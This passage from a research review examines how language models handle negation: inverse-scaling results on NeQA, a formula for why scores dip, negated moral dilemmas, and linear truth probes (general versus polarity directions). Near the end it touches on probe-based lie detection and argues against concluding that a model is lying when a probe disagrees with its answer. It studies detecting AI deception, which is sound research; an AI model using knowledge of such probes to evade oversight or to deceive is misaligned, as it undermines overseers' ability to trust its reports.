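"What is not the capital of Spain?" has a different problem, because hardly anyone would need to ask it. A reader could reasonably suspect that the writer had typed "not" by mistake, and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues' checking instructions required each negated sentence to be grammatical and to make clear what it negated, but allowed sentences that, like this one, would be unusual in conversation.

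A model's suspicion that the "not" is a slip is unlikely to explain most of the errors, though. A model that corrected slips should do so about as readily for France as for Spain, but the models Yoon and colleagues tested usually repeated an answer more often when it was also their default. The explanation also does not fit BERT, which completed statements and had no questioner to help. Researchers could test the explanation on an assistant by telling it beforehand that the "not" is intentional. If the assistant then stopped answering "Madrid", it had probably been correcting a supposed mistake.

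### A fairer test

A fair test of stored facts has to combine the advantages of these designs. It should use only facts for which the model completes the affirmative version correctly, and give enough context to leave one right answer, as the pictures of shapes did. One possible question is "Of Madrid and Seville, the city that is not the capital of Spain is ___". If the model had not stored the capital, its answer would be a guess. Researchers should also swap the order of the cities and try a harmless extra word, such as "currently", in place of "not". Some questions should exclude the city the model names most often, so that it cannot succeed by giving the same answer every time.

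Despite these objections, Kassner and Schütze's evidence still shows that BERT handles "not" badly. Their rank correlations and overlap figures exaggerate the problem, but BERT put most of its probability on some plainly false completions and failed the controlled test in which context ruled the answer out. Their broader conclusion that pretrained models largely do not learn what negation means is harder to defend, because RoBERTa-large learned a good deal about it from predicting missing words.

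## Whether larger and better-trained models still fail on negation

RoBERTa-large handled "not" better than BERT without special training on negation, but at first many newer and larger models got worse at it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. One of the 11 winning entries was NeQA, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions with "not" added after "is". One question asks the model to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog" or "pigeon".

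Adding "not" swaps the right and wrong answers, so a model that can answer the original question but doesn't account for "not" will choose wrongly. Small models scored about 50%, which is chance. Once training took more than roughly 10^22 arithmetic operations, many model families fell below chance, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the contest. Scores for a version of GPT-3 trained further on highly rated responses fell and then recovered. Google's PaLM improved slightly at its largest size but still did worse than the smallest PaLM model.

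McKenzie and colleagues attribute the fall to a *distractor task*, an easier task that a model can confuse with the intended one. Small models cannot handle the multiple-choice format, so they answer at random. Larger models can recall that a beagle is a dog but cannot apply "not", so they choose "dog". If a still larger model can also apply "not", its score should rise again.

### Why scores fall before they rise

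Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, put this explanation into a formula. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original question and n the chance that it applies the negation. With two possible answers, its score on the negated question is:

score = an + (1 − a)(1 − n)

The first term covers cases where the model knows the original answer and applies "not". The second covers cases where two mistakes cancel out, because the model would have answered the original question wrongly and also ignores "not". Three invented models illustrate the effect:

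- A small model guesses on the original questions and rarely applies "not". With a = 0.5 and n = 0.1, it scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.
- A larger model knows most of the answers but still rarely applies "not". With a = 0.9 and n = 0.1, it scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.
- A model that knows the answers and usually applies "not" has a = 0.9 and n = 0.9. It scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The formula is equivalent to score = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(n − 0.5). If a model does better than chance on the original questions, its score is below 50% whenever n is below 0.5, and learning more facts lowers it further. Once n passes 0.5, learning more facts raises the score.

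Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a larger version of NeQA with 1,718 questions, many of them from negated LAMA. Their main results use 100 questions from groups in which larger models did better on the original versions, which makes the fall easier to see than in a random selection. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five models that OpenAI had trained beyond the original GPT-3. The last two are later versions of davinci, so their better scores may be due more to training than to size.

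| Model | Original questions | Telling original and negated questions apart | Negated questions | Negated questions, after examples with worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 45 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 48 | 47 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 31 | 89 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 56 | 98 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 71 | 98 |

Accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily, while the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart jumped from chance to 95%. In between, the score on negated questions fell to 31%. The formula predicts this fall, but it is less good at predicting the actual scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate n by rescaling the third column so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. For davinci-v2 this gives n = 0.9 and a predicted score of 85%, but the model scored only 56%. They present the formula to explain trends, not to calculate scores.

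The gap for davinci-v2 resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found between sensitivity and accuracy. The model could nearly always detect a negation in a question, but it often failed to choose the answer that the negation required.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the frequency of negation in training matters. They trained GPT-2 models of different sizes on sentences that expressed a positive or negative opinion, each followed by a statement such as "This does suggest it is good". When 0.01% of the added statements contained "not", larger models did worse on negated statements. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% it rose throughout. When the models went through the data three times instead of once, performance began to recover at a smaller model size.

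This result supports Kassner and Schütze's suggestion that negation is too rare in training text. It also resembles the recovery from overshadowing that Huang and colleagues observed. In both cases, more training can correct an error that would look permanent if researchers tested the model too early.

### Early evidence on post-training

Two other papers from 2023 suggest that training is a more promising remedy than larger models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation tasks. Larger models did no better or did worse, and only training to follow instructions reduced the problem. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a test of about 400,000 sentences and found that further training improved performance but did not fully solve the problem.

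However, post-training did not always help. In the contest that included NeQA, Anthropic models trained with human feedback also scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues gave the models plain text rather than dialogues like those used in post-training, so the test may have understated their ability.

The prompt also made a large difference. Showing models a few negated questions with the right answers often made them worse. Cohere's two largest models fell from 38% to 8%, and davinci in the table above fell from 31% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format from these examples but not how "not" changes the answer. When the examples also included worked reasoning, the two Cohere models scored 75% and davinci 89%. The largest Jurassic model, from AI21 Labs, stayed at chance even with worked reasoning.

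### Negated questions in 2026

Yoon and colleagues ran a much larger test of recent models. They built 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks, and used about half of the pairs for the final evaluation. The negated versions contain "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Two of the benchmarks test facts recalled from memory, two include text about invented people and places, and two include pictures.

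Their main measure is the *answer change rate*, the share of originally correct answers that change under negation. Unlike Kassner and Schütze's overlap measure, it leaves out questions the model first answered wrongly. They used another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge whether two answers meant the same thing, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges in 98% of the cases they checked.

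The table gives the results in per cent. The three middle columns each average two benchmarks.

| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed: facts from memory | Answer changed: supplied text | Answer changed: pictures | Answer changed: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 75.0 | 62.6 |
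| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 60.7 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.4 | 29.5 | not tested | 28.9 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | not tested | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 49.5 | 35.4 | 59.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 51.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

Even the best model repeated its answer in more than a third of cases. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did not stand out from the open ones. When models changed their answers, 87 to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of "Madrid".

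The tendency to repeat confident answers was stronger in some of the open models than in others. Even so, it is a reason not to use confidence to decide which facts a model can reason with, because a model may be least able to rule out the answers it gives most confidently.

### Perfect scores on stated rules

A different test from the same year gives a far better picture of the strongest models. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked whether a particular proposition was true. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

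The right answer can depend on how one interprets "not". Suppose that e is true if f is not true, and f is true if e is not true. There are two consistent solutions, one in which only e is true and one in which only f is true. The researchers named one of four interpretations in each prompt:

- Under the *credulous* interpretation, e is true because it is true in at least one solution.
- Under the *sceptical* interpretation, the answer for e is "no" because e is not true in every solution.
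- Under the *well-founded* interpretation, the value of e is undefined because nothing outside the loop settles it.
- Under *negation as failure*, a program treats a proposition as false if it cannot prove it. Here the program goes round the loop forever, so the answer is "cannot be determined".

The researchers generated 120 sets of rules of similar complexity and used logic programs to find the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under all four interpretations. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98 to 100% under three of them and 81% under the well-founded one, where it tended to treat "undefined" as "false".

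Three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 31 and 74%. Under each interpretation, one answer is right for three-quarters of the rule sets, so always giving that answer would score 75%, more than any of these models did. The open models also changed their answers in 54 to 67% of cases when the researchers reordered the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

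### How one model can produce both results

Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model in both tests. It gave the same answer to the negated question as to the original in about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases, but made no mistakes in Bao and colleagues' main test. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models, so their scores can't be compared in the same way.

The difference may arise partly because Bao and colleagues put all the facts and rules in the prompt, so the models had nothing to recall. This can't explain all of it, because two of Yoon and colleagues' benchmarks also supplied the relevant text, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer less often on those (51.0%) than when it had to recall the facts (58.7%). GPT-5.6 Luna showed a larger gap in the same direction.

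Reasoning probably explains more. In the examples that Bao and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 goes through the rules one at a time before it answers. Yoon and colleagues do not give the reasoning settings for the two commercial models when they describe their evaluation, and those models may have answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning had already turned some of the worst scores on NeQA into some of the best. Asking Claude Sonnet 5 the same negated questions with and without reasoning would show how much reasoning explains.

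The two tests also word negation differently. In Bao and colleagues' test of stated rules, "not" appears inside the rules, the prompt includes instructions for interpreting it, and a model that ignores it will usually go wrong. Yoon and colleagues ask odder questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", without such instructions. Bao and colleagues' test therefore measures whether a model can work out the consequences of a negation it has been told to attend to, while Yoon and colleagues' test also depends on whether the model attends to the negation at all.

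Bao and colleagues tested the commercial models on artificial rules of a fixed complexity, and they caution that the perfect scores may not extend to arbitrary problems.

### Negated moral questions

Negation can also affect how models respond to questions with no agreed answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

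Elkins and Chun counted a response as endorsing the action if the model agreed with the "should" version or disagreed with the "should not" version. A model with a consistent view should therefore endorse the action equally often for both versions. The table gives the endorsement rates, in per cent, across all the dilemmas.

| Models | "should" | "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24 | 77 |
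| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 34 |
| Four Chinese models | 37 | 21 |

The small models disagreed with the "should" version 76% of the time and with the "should not" version 77% of the time, so adding "not" made almost no difference to their answers. They may have ignored the word or tended to choose "disagree" whatever the statement was. The 77% therefore does not mean that they usually favoured robbery and similar acts.

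Human annotators also found that the measure exaggerates support for the actions. Of 102 responses that it counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed it. After the annotators' corrections, support across all the models was 34% for the "should" version and 26% for the "should not" version. The small open models' explanations contradicted their decisions in 32% of the responses checked, compared with 3 to 5% for the other groups. The models had to state their decision before explaining it, so they could not use the explanation to correct a hasty answer.

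Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, extended the comparison to 23 models. They measured the difference between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small open models averaged 0.81, and each of the two groups of commercial models averaged 0.36. But two of the four wordings change more than the word "not", so the measure captures sensitivity to wording in general. One of them, for example, says that the man should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. The two audits also have the same authors, the same dilemmas and many of the same models, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

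Elkins and Chun suggest that commercial models are more stable because their developers invest more in alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want, but they did not measure that investment. The open models in the first audit had 1 to 4 billion weights, while Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, was counted as one of the Chinese commercial models. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of openness from that of size. One commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also as unstable as two of the small open models, with the same score of 0.71.

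### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

Small models may simply tend to answer "disagree", which would fit a wider pattern of models favouring one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that he might be there. It measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and reported the lower figure, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only nine models did better than chance, because most tended to give the same answer regardless of the logic.

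The same paper compared different ways of negating a question. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" and "Is it incorrect that Savir might be at the party?" have the same literal meaning, but models answered them with very different accuracy. Across questions with the same meaning, the gaps reached 64 percentage points. Part of this difference may be reasonable, since people often use "Is it not correct that" to invite agreement. But the gaps mean that a single wording cannot establish how well a model handles negation, and that a low score may reflect a preference for "yes" or "no" rather than difficulty with negation.

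### What size, post-training and reasoning change

Within a family, larger models now seem to handle negation better. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Gemma 3's answer change rate rose from 39.1% with 4 billion weights to 62.6% with 27 billion, the reverse of the early trend on NeQA. Size is less predictive across families. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answers more often than the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, and the second moral audit found no significant relationship between size and stability. Comparisons between models are also slightly uneven, because each model's rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly, which may be harder for a stronger model.

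Post-training can greatly improve how models handle negation, but only if it teaches the right thing. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B with a method that requires a larger shift away from an answer when the model is more confident in it. They trained it on questions from one benchmark, and its answer change rate on the other five rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 37%, so the model improved without learning more facts, as BERT did in earlier retraining experiments.

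Two other training methods changed the answer about as often, so they would also look successful by that measure alone, but the changes were less useful. Ordinary training on example answers raised the rate of changed answers to 86.5%, but largely by teaching the model a few stock answers. When the answer to avoid was also the model's most common one under negation, the rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. Training with the penalty that Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT raised the overall rate to 89.4%, but only 58% of the changed answers were of the right kind.

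Training can also fail to carry over to new wordings. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on correct reasoning about rules presented as stories, and its score on 44 new problems of that kind rose from 18 to 40. When they presented the same problems as abstract propositions, its score went from 30 to 28.

Reasoning has produced some of the largest improvements, though the gains vary between models. In the first moral audit, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20 for instability, compared with 0.47 for the version that does not. Elkins and Chun found smaller gains in other model families, and in some cases reasoning made the answers less stable. The versions may differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

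Bao and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling the three open models to work out the value of every proposition before answering. On 44 problems that used the well-founded interpretation, accuracy among responses with a readable answer rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 49% to 62% for Llama 3 and from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, yet it scored only 31% under the well-founded interpretation in the main test. When the right answer was "undefined", it reached that conclusion in its reasoning 80% of the time but chose the matching option only 26% of the time. In some of the other cases it gave the right answer in words that the scoring program missed, and in others it abandoned a correct conclusion before answering.

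## Whether a signal of truth inside the model survives negation

A model that answers without reasoning could fail much as DeepSeek-R1 does, by reaching the right conclusion and then giving the wrong answer. Its activations might mark "Birds cannot fly" as false even though the model assigns the sentence a high probability. Researchers look for such a signal by training small classifiers, called classifier probes, on a model's activations.

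They run labelled statements through the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Japan" (false), and record the activations at one layer. They usually take them from the end of the statement, because earlier positions in a left-to-right model have no information about the words that follow. The simplest probes are linear. After subtracting the average activations, they compute

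score = w · a

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The weights define a truth direction, since moving the activations along it raises the score.

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same two names, but only the first sentence is true. If one probe classifies both correctly, the model has probably combined the fact with "not", as it must if it holds the right information. If the probe gives both sentences high scores, it may be detecting only that the two names go together, as Kassner and Schütze's account would suggest.

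### Early probes and negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the probes as small neural networks and the data as 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned something about one subject. The probes generally did well.

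Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and then negated some of the statements about companies and scientific facts. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. "Without negations" means that the probes were trained only on affirmative statements about topics other than the one tested. "With negations" means that they were trained on affirmative statements about every topic, plus negated statements about companies when the test was on scientific facts, or about scientific facts when the test was on companies.

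| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, without negations | Negated facts, with negations | Companies | Negated companies, without negations | Negated companies, with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only where it had been wrong about the original, so it would score roughly 18% on the negated facts. The probes scored between these two figures, at 37 to 41%, so "not" changed their output somewhat, but not enough to match guessing.

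Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in negated ones, rather than a representation of truth itself. The results do not show whether the model also had a signal of truth that the probes missed.

### Likely statements and true statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to answer this by testing Meta's Llama 2 models on simpler statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, true and false statements of the same kind formed clearly separate groups along a straight line through the activations.

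In the early layers of the 13-billion-weight model, the lines for affirmative and negated statements about cities pointed in opposite directions, so true negated statements lay where false affirmative ones did. The lines were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the activations reflected only how likely the text was. For affirmative statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log-probability from the largest Llama 2 model was 0.85. It was −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" was France, the same failure Kassner and Schütze found in BERT. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability did not match.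 Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities did much better on the negated Spanish translation statements than probes trained on the affirmative ones alone. In these models, the activations held information about truth that the probability of the text did not.

### The algebra of truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, accounted for the failures with two directions. One is a general truth direction, t_G. The other, t_P, separates true from false statements in a way that depends on polarity. For each statement, the activations are approximately

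a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Four statements about Paris show how the terms behave.

| Statement | τ (truth) | p (polarity) | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
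| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whether or not the sentence is true. So for simple statements like these, t_P marks whether the two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might have such a feature, which they called "close association".

Setting p to +1 or −1 gives the direction along which each kind of statement varies:

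- affirmative statements: a = μ + τ(t_G + t_P)
- negated statements: a = μ + τ(t_G − t_P)

A simple probe trained on affirmative statements takes the average for the true ones minus the average for the false ones. The result points along t_G + t_P. Applied to a true negated statement, after subtracting μ, this probe gives

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. The terms that multiply t_G by t_P cancel, so the result holds whatever the angle between them. Suppose that t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2. A true negated statement then scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one +3, and the probe gets all of them backwards. With the lengths exchanged, it gets them all right. If the lengths are equal, every negated statement scores 0 and the probe cannot separate them.

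Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements avoids the problem, because (t_G + t_P) + (t_G − t_P) = 2t_G, so the part that depends on polarity cancels. Levinstein and Herrmann included negated statements when training their second set of probes, but the probes still did poorly. This may be partly because there were so few negated statements. For the test on negated facts, the training data held 550 of them and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could do well in training while getting most of the negated ones wrong.

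Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple falsehoods with 95% accuracy and more complex lies from realistic scenarios with 82%.

*Social Priors* (2026) applied the same method to the much larger Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations. It reports *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is completely reversed. The general direction had an AUC of 1.0 for affirmative statements and for negated ones. On 200 new statements, its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in the 15 models tested. However, when the threshold was set so that only 1% of the false statements passed, typically only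 half of the true ones passed.

### Early and later layers

Bürger and colleagues did their main analysis at a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four assistants. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions. They report the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

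The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. Their AUC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The same kind of probe classified negated statements well in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for the larger share and t_P's share declined.

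These shares fit the algebra. If the two directions are at right angles and the statements are balanced, each share is proportional to the squared length of its direction. At layer 7, |t_G|² − |t_P|² is proportional to 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should give reversed results. The difference is about zero at layer 12 and positive after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the balance Bürger and colleagues saw is a stage in the model's processing. The model seems to link "Paris" and "France" early on and to combine this link with "not" some layers later. This fits the attention heads that Zhou and colleagues found around layer 14 of the base version.

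Depth does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should already have been dominant. They also used an older model and less uniform statements, and recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Marks and Tegmark noticed that activations at the last word sometimes reflect the word itself. For instance, all statements ending in "China" grouped together. However, Levinstein and Herrmann saw little difference between the two positions in a first test.

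The signal of truth seems to survive negation better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its assistant version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, so Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes.

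The choice of layer could also explain their results. They used one layer for each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart, and this was layer 12 or 13 in all the smaller models. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so small differences between topics could decide whether a probe succeeds there. Probes on the smaller models might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. They also set a low standard for success, counting any AUC above 0.5.

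Bao, Zhang and colleagues ruled out that the probes create the signal themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

### Post-training and negated statements

Even if a model has a truth direction that works for negated statements, its answers may not reflect it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes for truth with the answers of six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. The test used 748 matched pairs of negated statements about cities from Marks and Tegmark, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (true). Laubrock asked each model whether a statement was true or false and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, averaged over both orders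 of the options in the question. The probes used the activations at the last position of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the layers.

Laubrock reports *sensitivity* (d′) from signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer. Zhou and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. The formula is d′ = √2 × z(AUC), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, a negative value means that false statements tended to look truer than true ones, and 4.54 is the highest value possible with 748 pairs.

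| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after first stage of post-training | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not available | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not available | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
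| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not available | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at or near the maximum for every model. The OLMo 2 base model's answers were much worse, with a d′ equivalent to an AUC of about 0.71, and the Apertus base model's were below chance, at about 0.27. Both models answered "False" to almost everything, but this bias does not affect d′. When Laubrock put the statement before the question, the Apertus base model's d′ fell to −2.13, or an AUC of about 0.07, which means it nearly always ranked false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The Gemma base models' low scores are less certain because these models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words.

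Post-training fixed the answers wherever the base model had done badly. It did not change Qwen3's answers, which were already perfect, and made OLMo 3's slightly worse. On affirmative statements about a wide range of facts, it changed little. The base models' answers to these statements already scored close to the probes, for example 1.79 against 2.15 for OLMo 2, and the probes scored far below the maximum. Laubrock infers that the model's knowledge limits its answers on those statements, whereas the negated statements require it to combine a well-known fact with "not".

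Laubrock located the repair in OLMo 2 and Apertus by joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. Both models still answered well when the first 8 of their 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the first post-trained version. When the first 16 layers came from the base model, the repair disappeared. Layers 9 to 16 were therefore essential, though the layers below them also contributed somewhat in Apertus.

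A second experiment copied activations from the post-trained version into the base model at chosen positions. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations for the words of the statement produced 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use a suitable signal when given one. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never produced more than 23%, and most of the repair appeared in the words after the statement, where the prompt asks for the answer.

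The training data may explain why post-training helps. The first-stage data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge something true or false, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus, many of which involved negated mathematical statements. In a separate experiment, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI writing. The model's d′ for authorship on new articles reached 4.28, compared with −0.30 after training on the conversations alone, but the same training pushed its answers on short chat messages below chance. Because this experiment tested authorship, it supports only by analogy the idea that a few thousand true-or-false questions corrected the answers about negated statements.

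### What a perfect probe score leaves open

Laubrock concludes from the perfect probe scores that every model had combined the fact with "not", but the scores do not show this, because the main probes for negated statements were trained only on negated statements. A negated statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country it names. Negated statements vary along t_G − t_P, so even if the model has no general truth direction (t_G is zero), a probe can classify them all correctly by using t_P with its sign reversed.

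In a more informative test, Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. Its d′ was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After the first stage of post-training, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. By the algebra, t_P was longer than t_G in both base models and shorter afterwards. Laubrock similarly takes the negative values as a sign that the direction in the base models marked whether city and country belong together, regardless of negation.

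The evidence that these two base models have a truth signal that survives negation is therefore weak, and their wrong answers could come directly from the association between the names. Something like the shortcut attention heads of Zhou and colleagues could still be overriding a correct signal, but the results can be explained without it. A negative value shows only that t_G was shorter than t_P, not that it was absent. Researchers could test whether it was absent by training one linear probe on affirmative and negated statements together, at the same position and layer. If t_G is zero, no such probe can score well on both kinds.

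The evidence is clearer for two other base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3, which judged all the negated statements correctly. They could not have done so from the association between the names alone.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its answers. To test this, researchers change the activations along a truth direction and see whether the answers change. Marks and Tegmark tested a Llama 2 model this way on Spanish translations. They gave it two labelled examples and a new statement, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and shifted the activations at the end of the new statement. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for calling a false statement true as confidently as the model did true statements.

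One direction was the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, computed from statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-weight model, this direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two directions classified the translations about equally well. How well a direction classifies statements is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

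All the statements in this test were affirmative, and for those a shift along t_P has the same effect as one along t_G, so the experiment cannot show that the model uses the general direction to judge negated statements. There is a hint that it does, because the direction found from both affirmative and negated statements worked better than one found from affirmative statements alone, which scored 0.77 and 0.90. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth, so changing a model's answer does not prove that a direction represents truth.

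*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found sets of directions that reliably reversed models' responses to factual statements, with little effect on unrelated behaviour. If many directions have this effect, the idea of a single truth direction is probably too simple.

Laubrock's results are more relevant to negation. In the first post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but not in the base models, shifting the activations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements moved the answers more than shifting them along control directions did. We would expect the base-model result if those models did not use that direction for their answers, though Laubrock treats the experiment as a check on the other results rather than independent evidence.

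*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) questions some researchers' conclusion that a model is lying when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. The paper distinguishes three kinds of disagreement, only one of which is deception. According to Poulis and colleagues, it also found that probes often give better-calibrated estimates where the model's own output is uncertain. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on negated statements can be right about truths that the model itself may never have worked out, which is another reason not to assume that the model is lying.

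### Context and role-play

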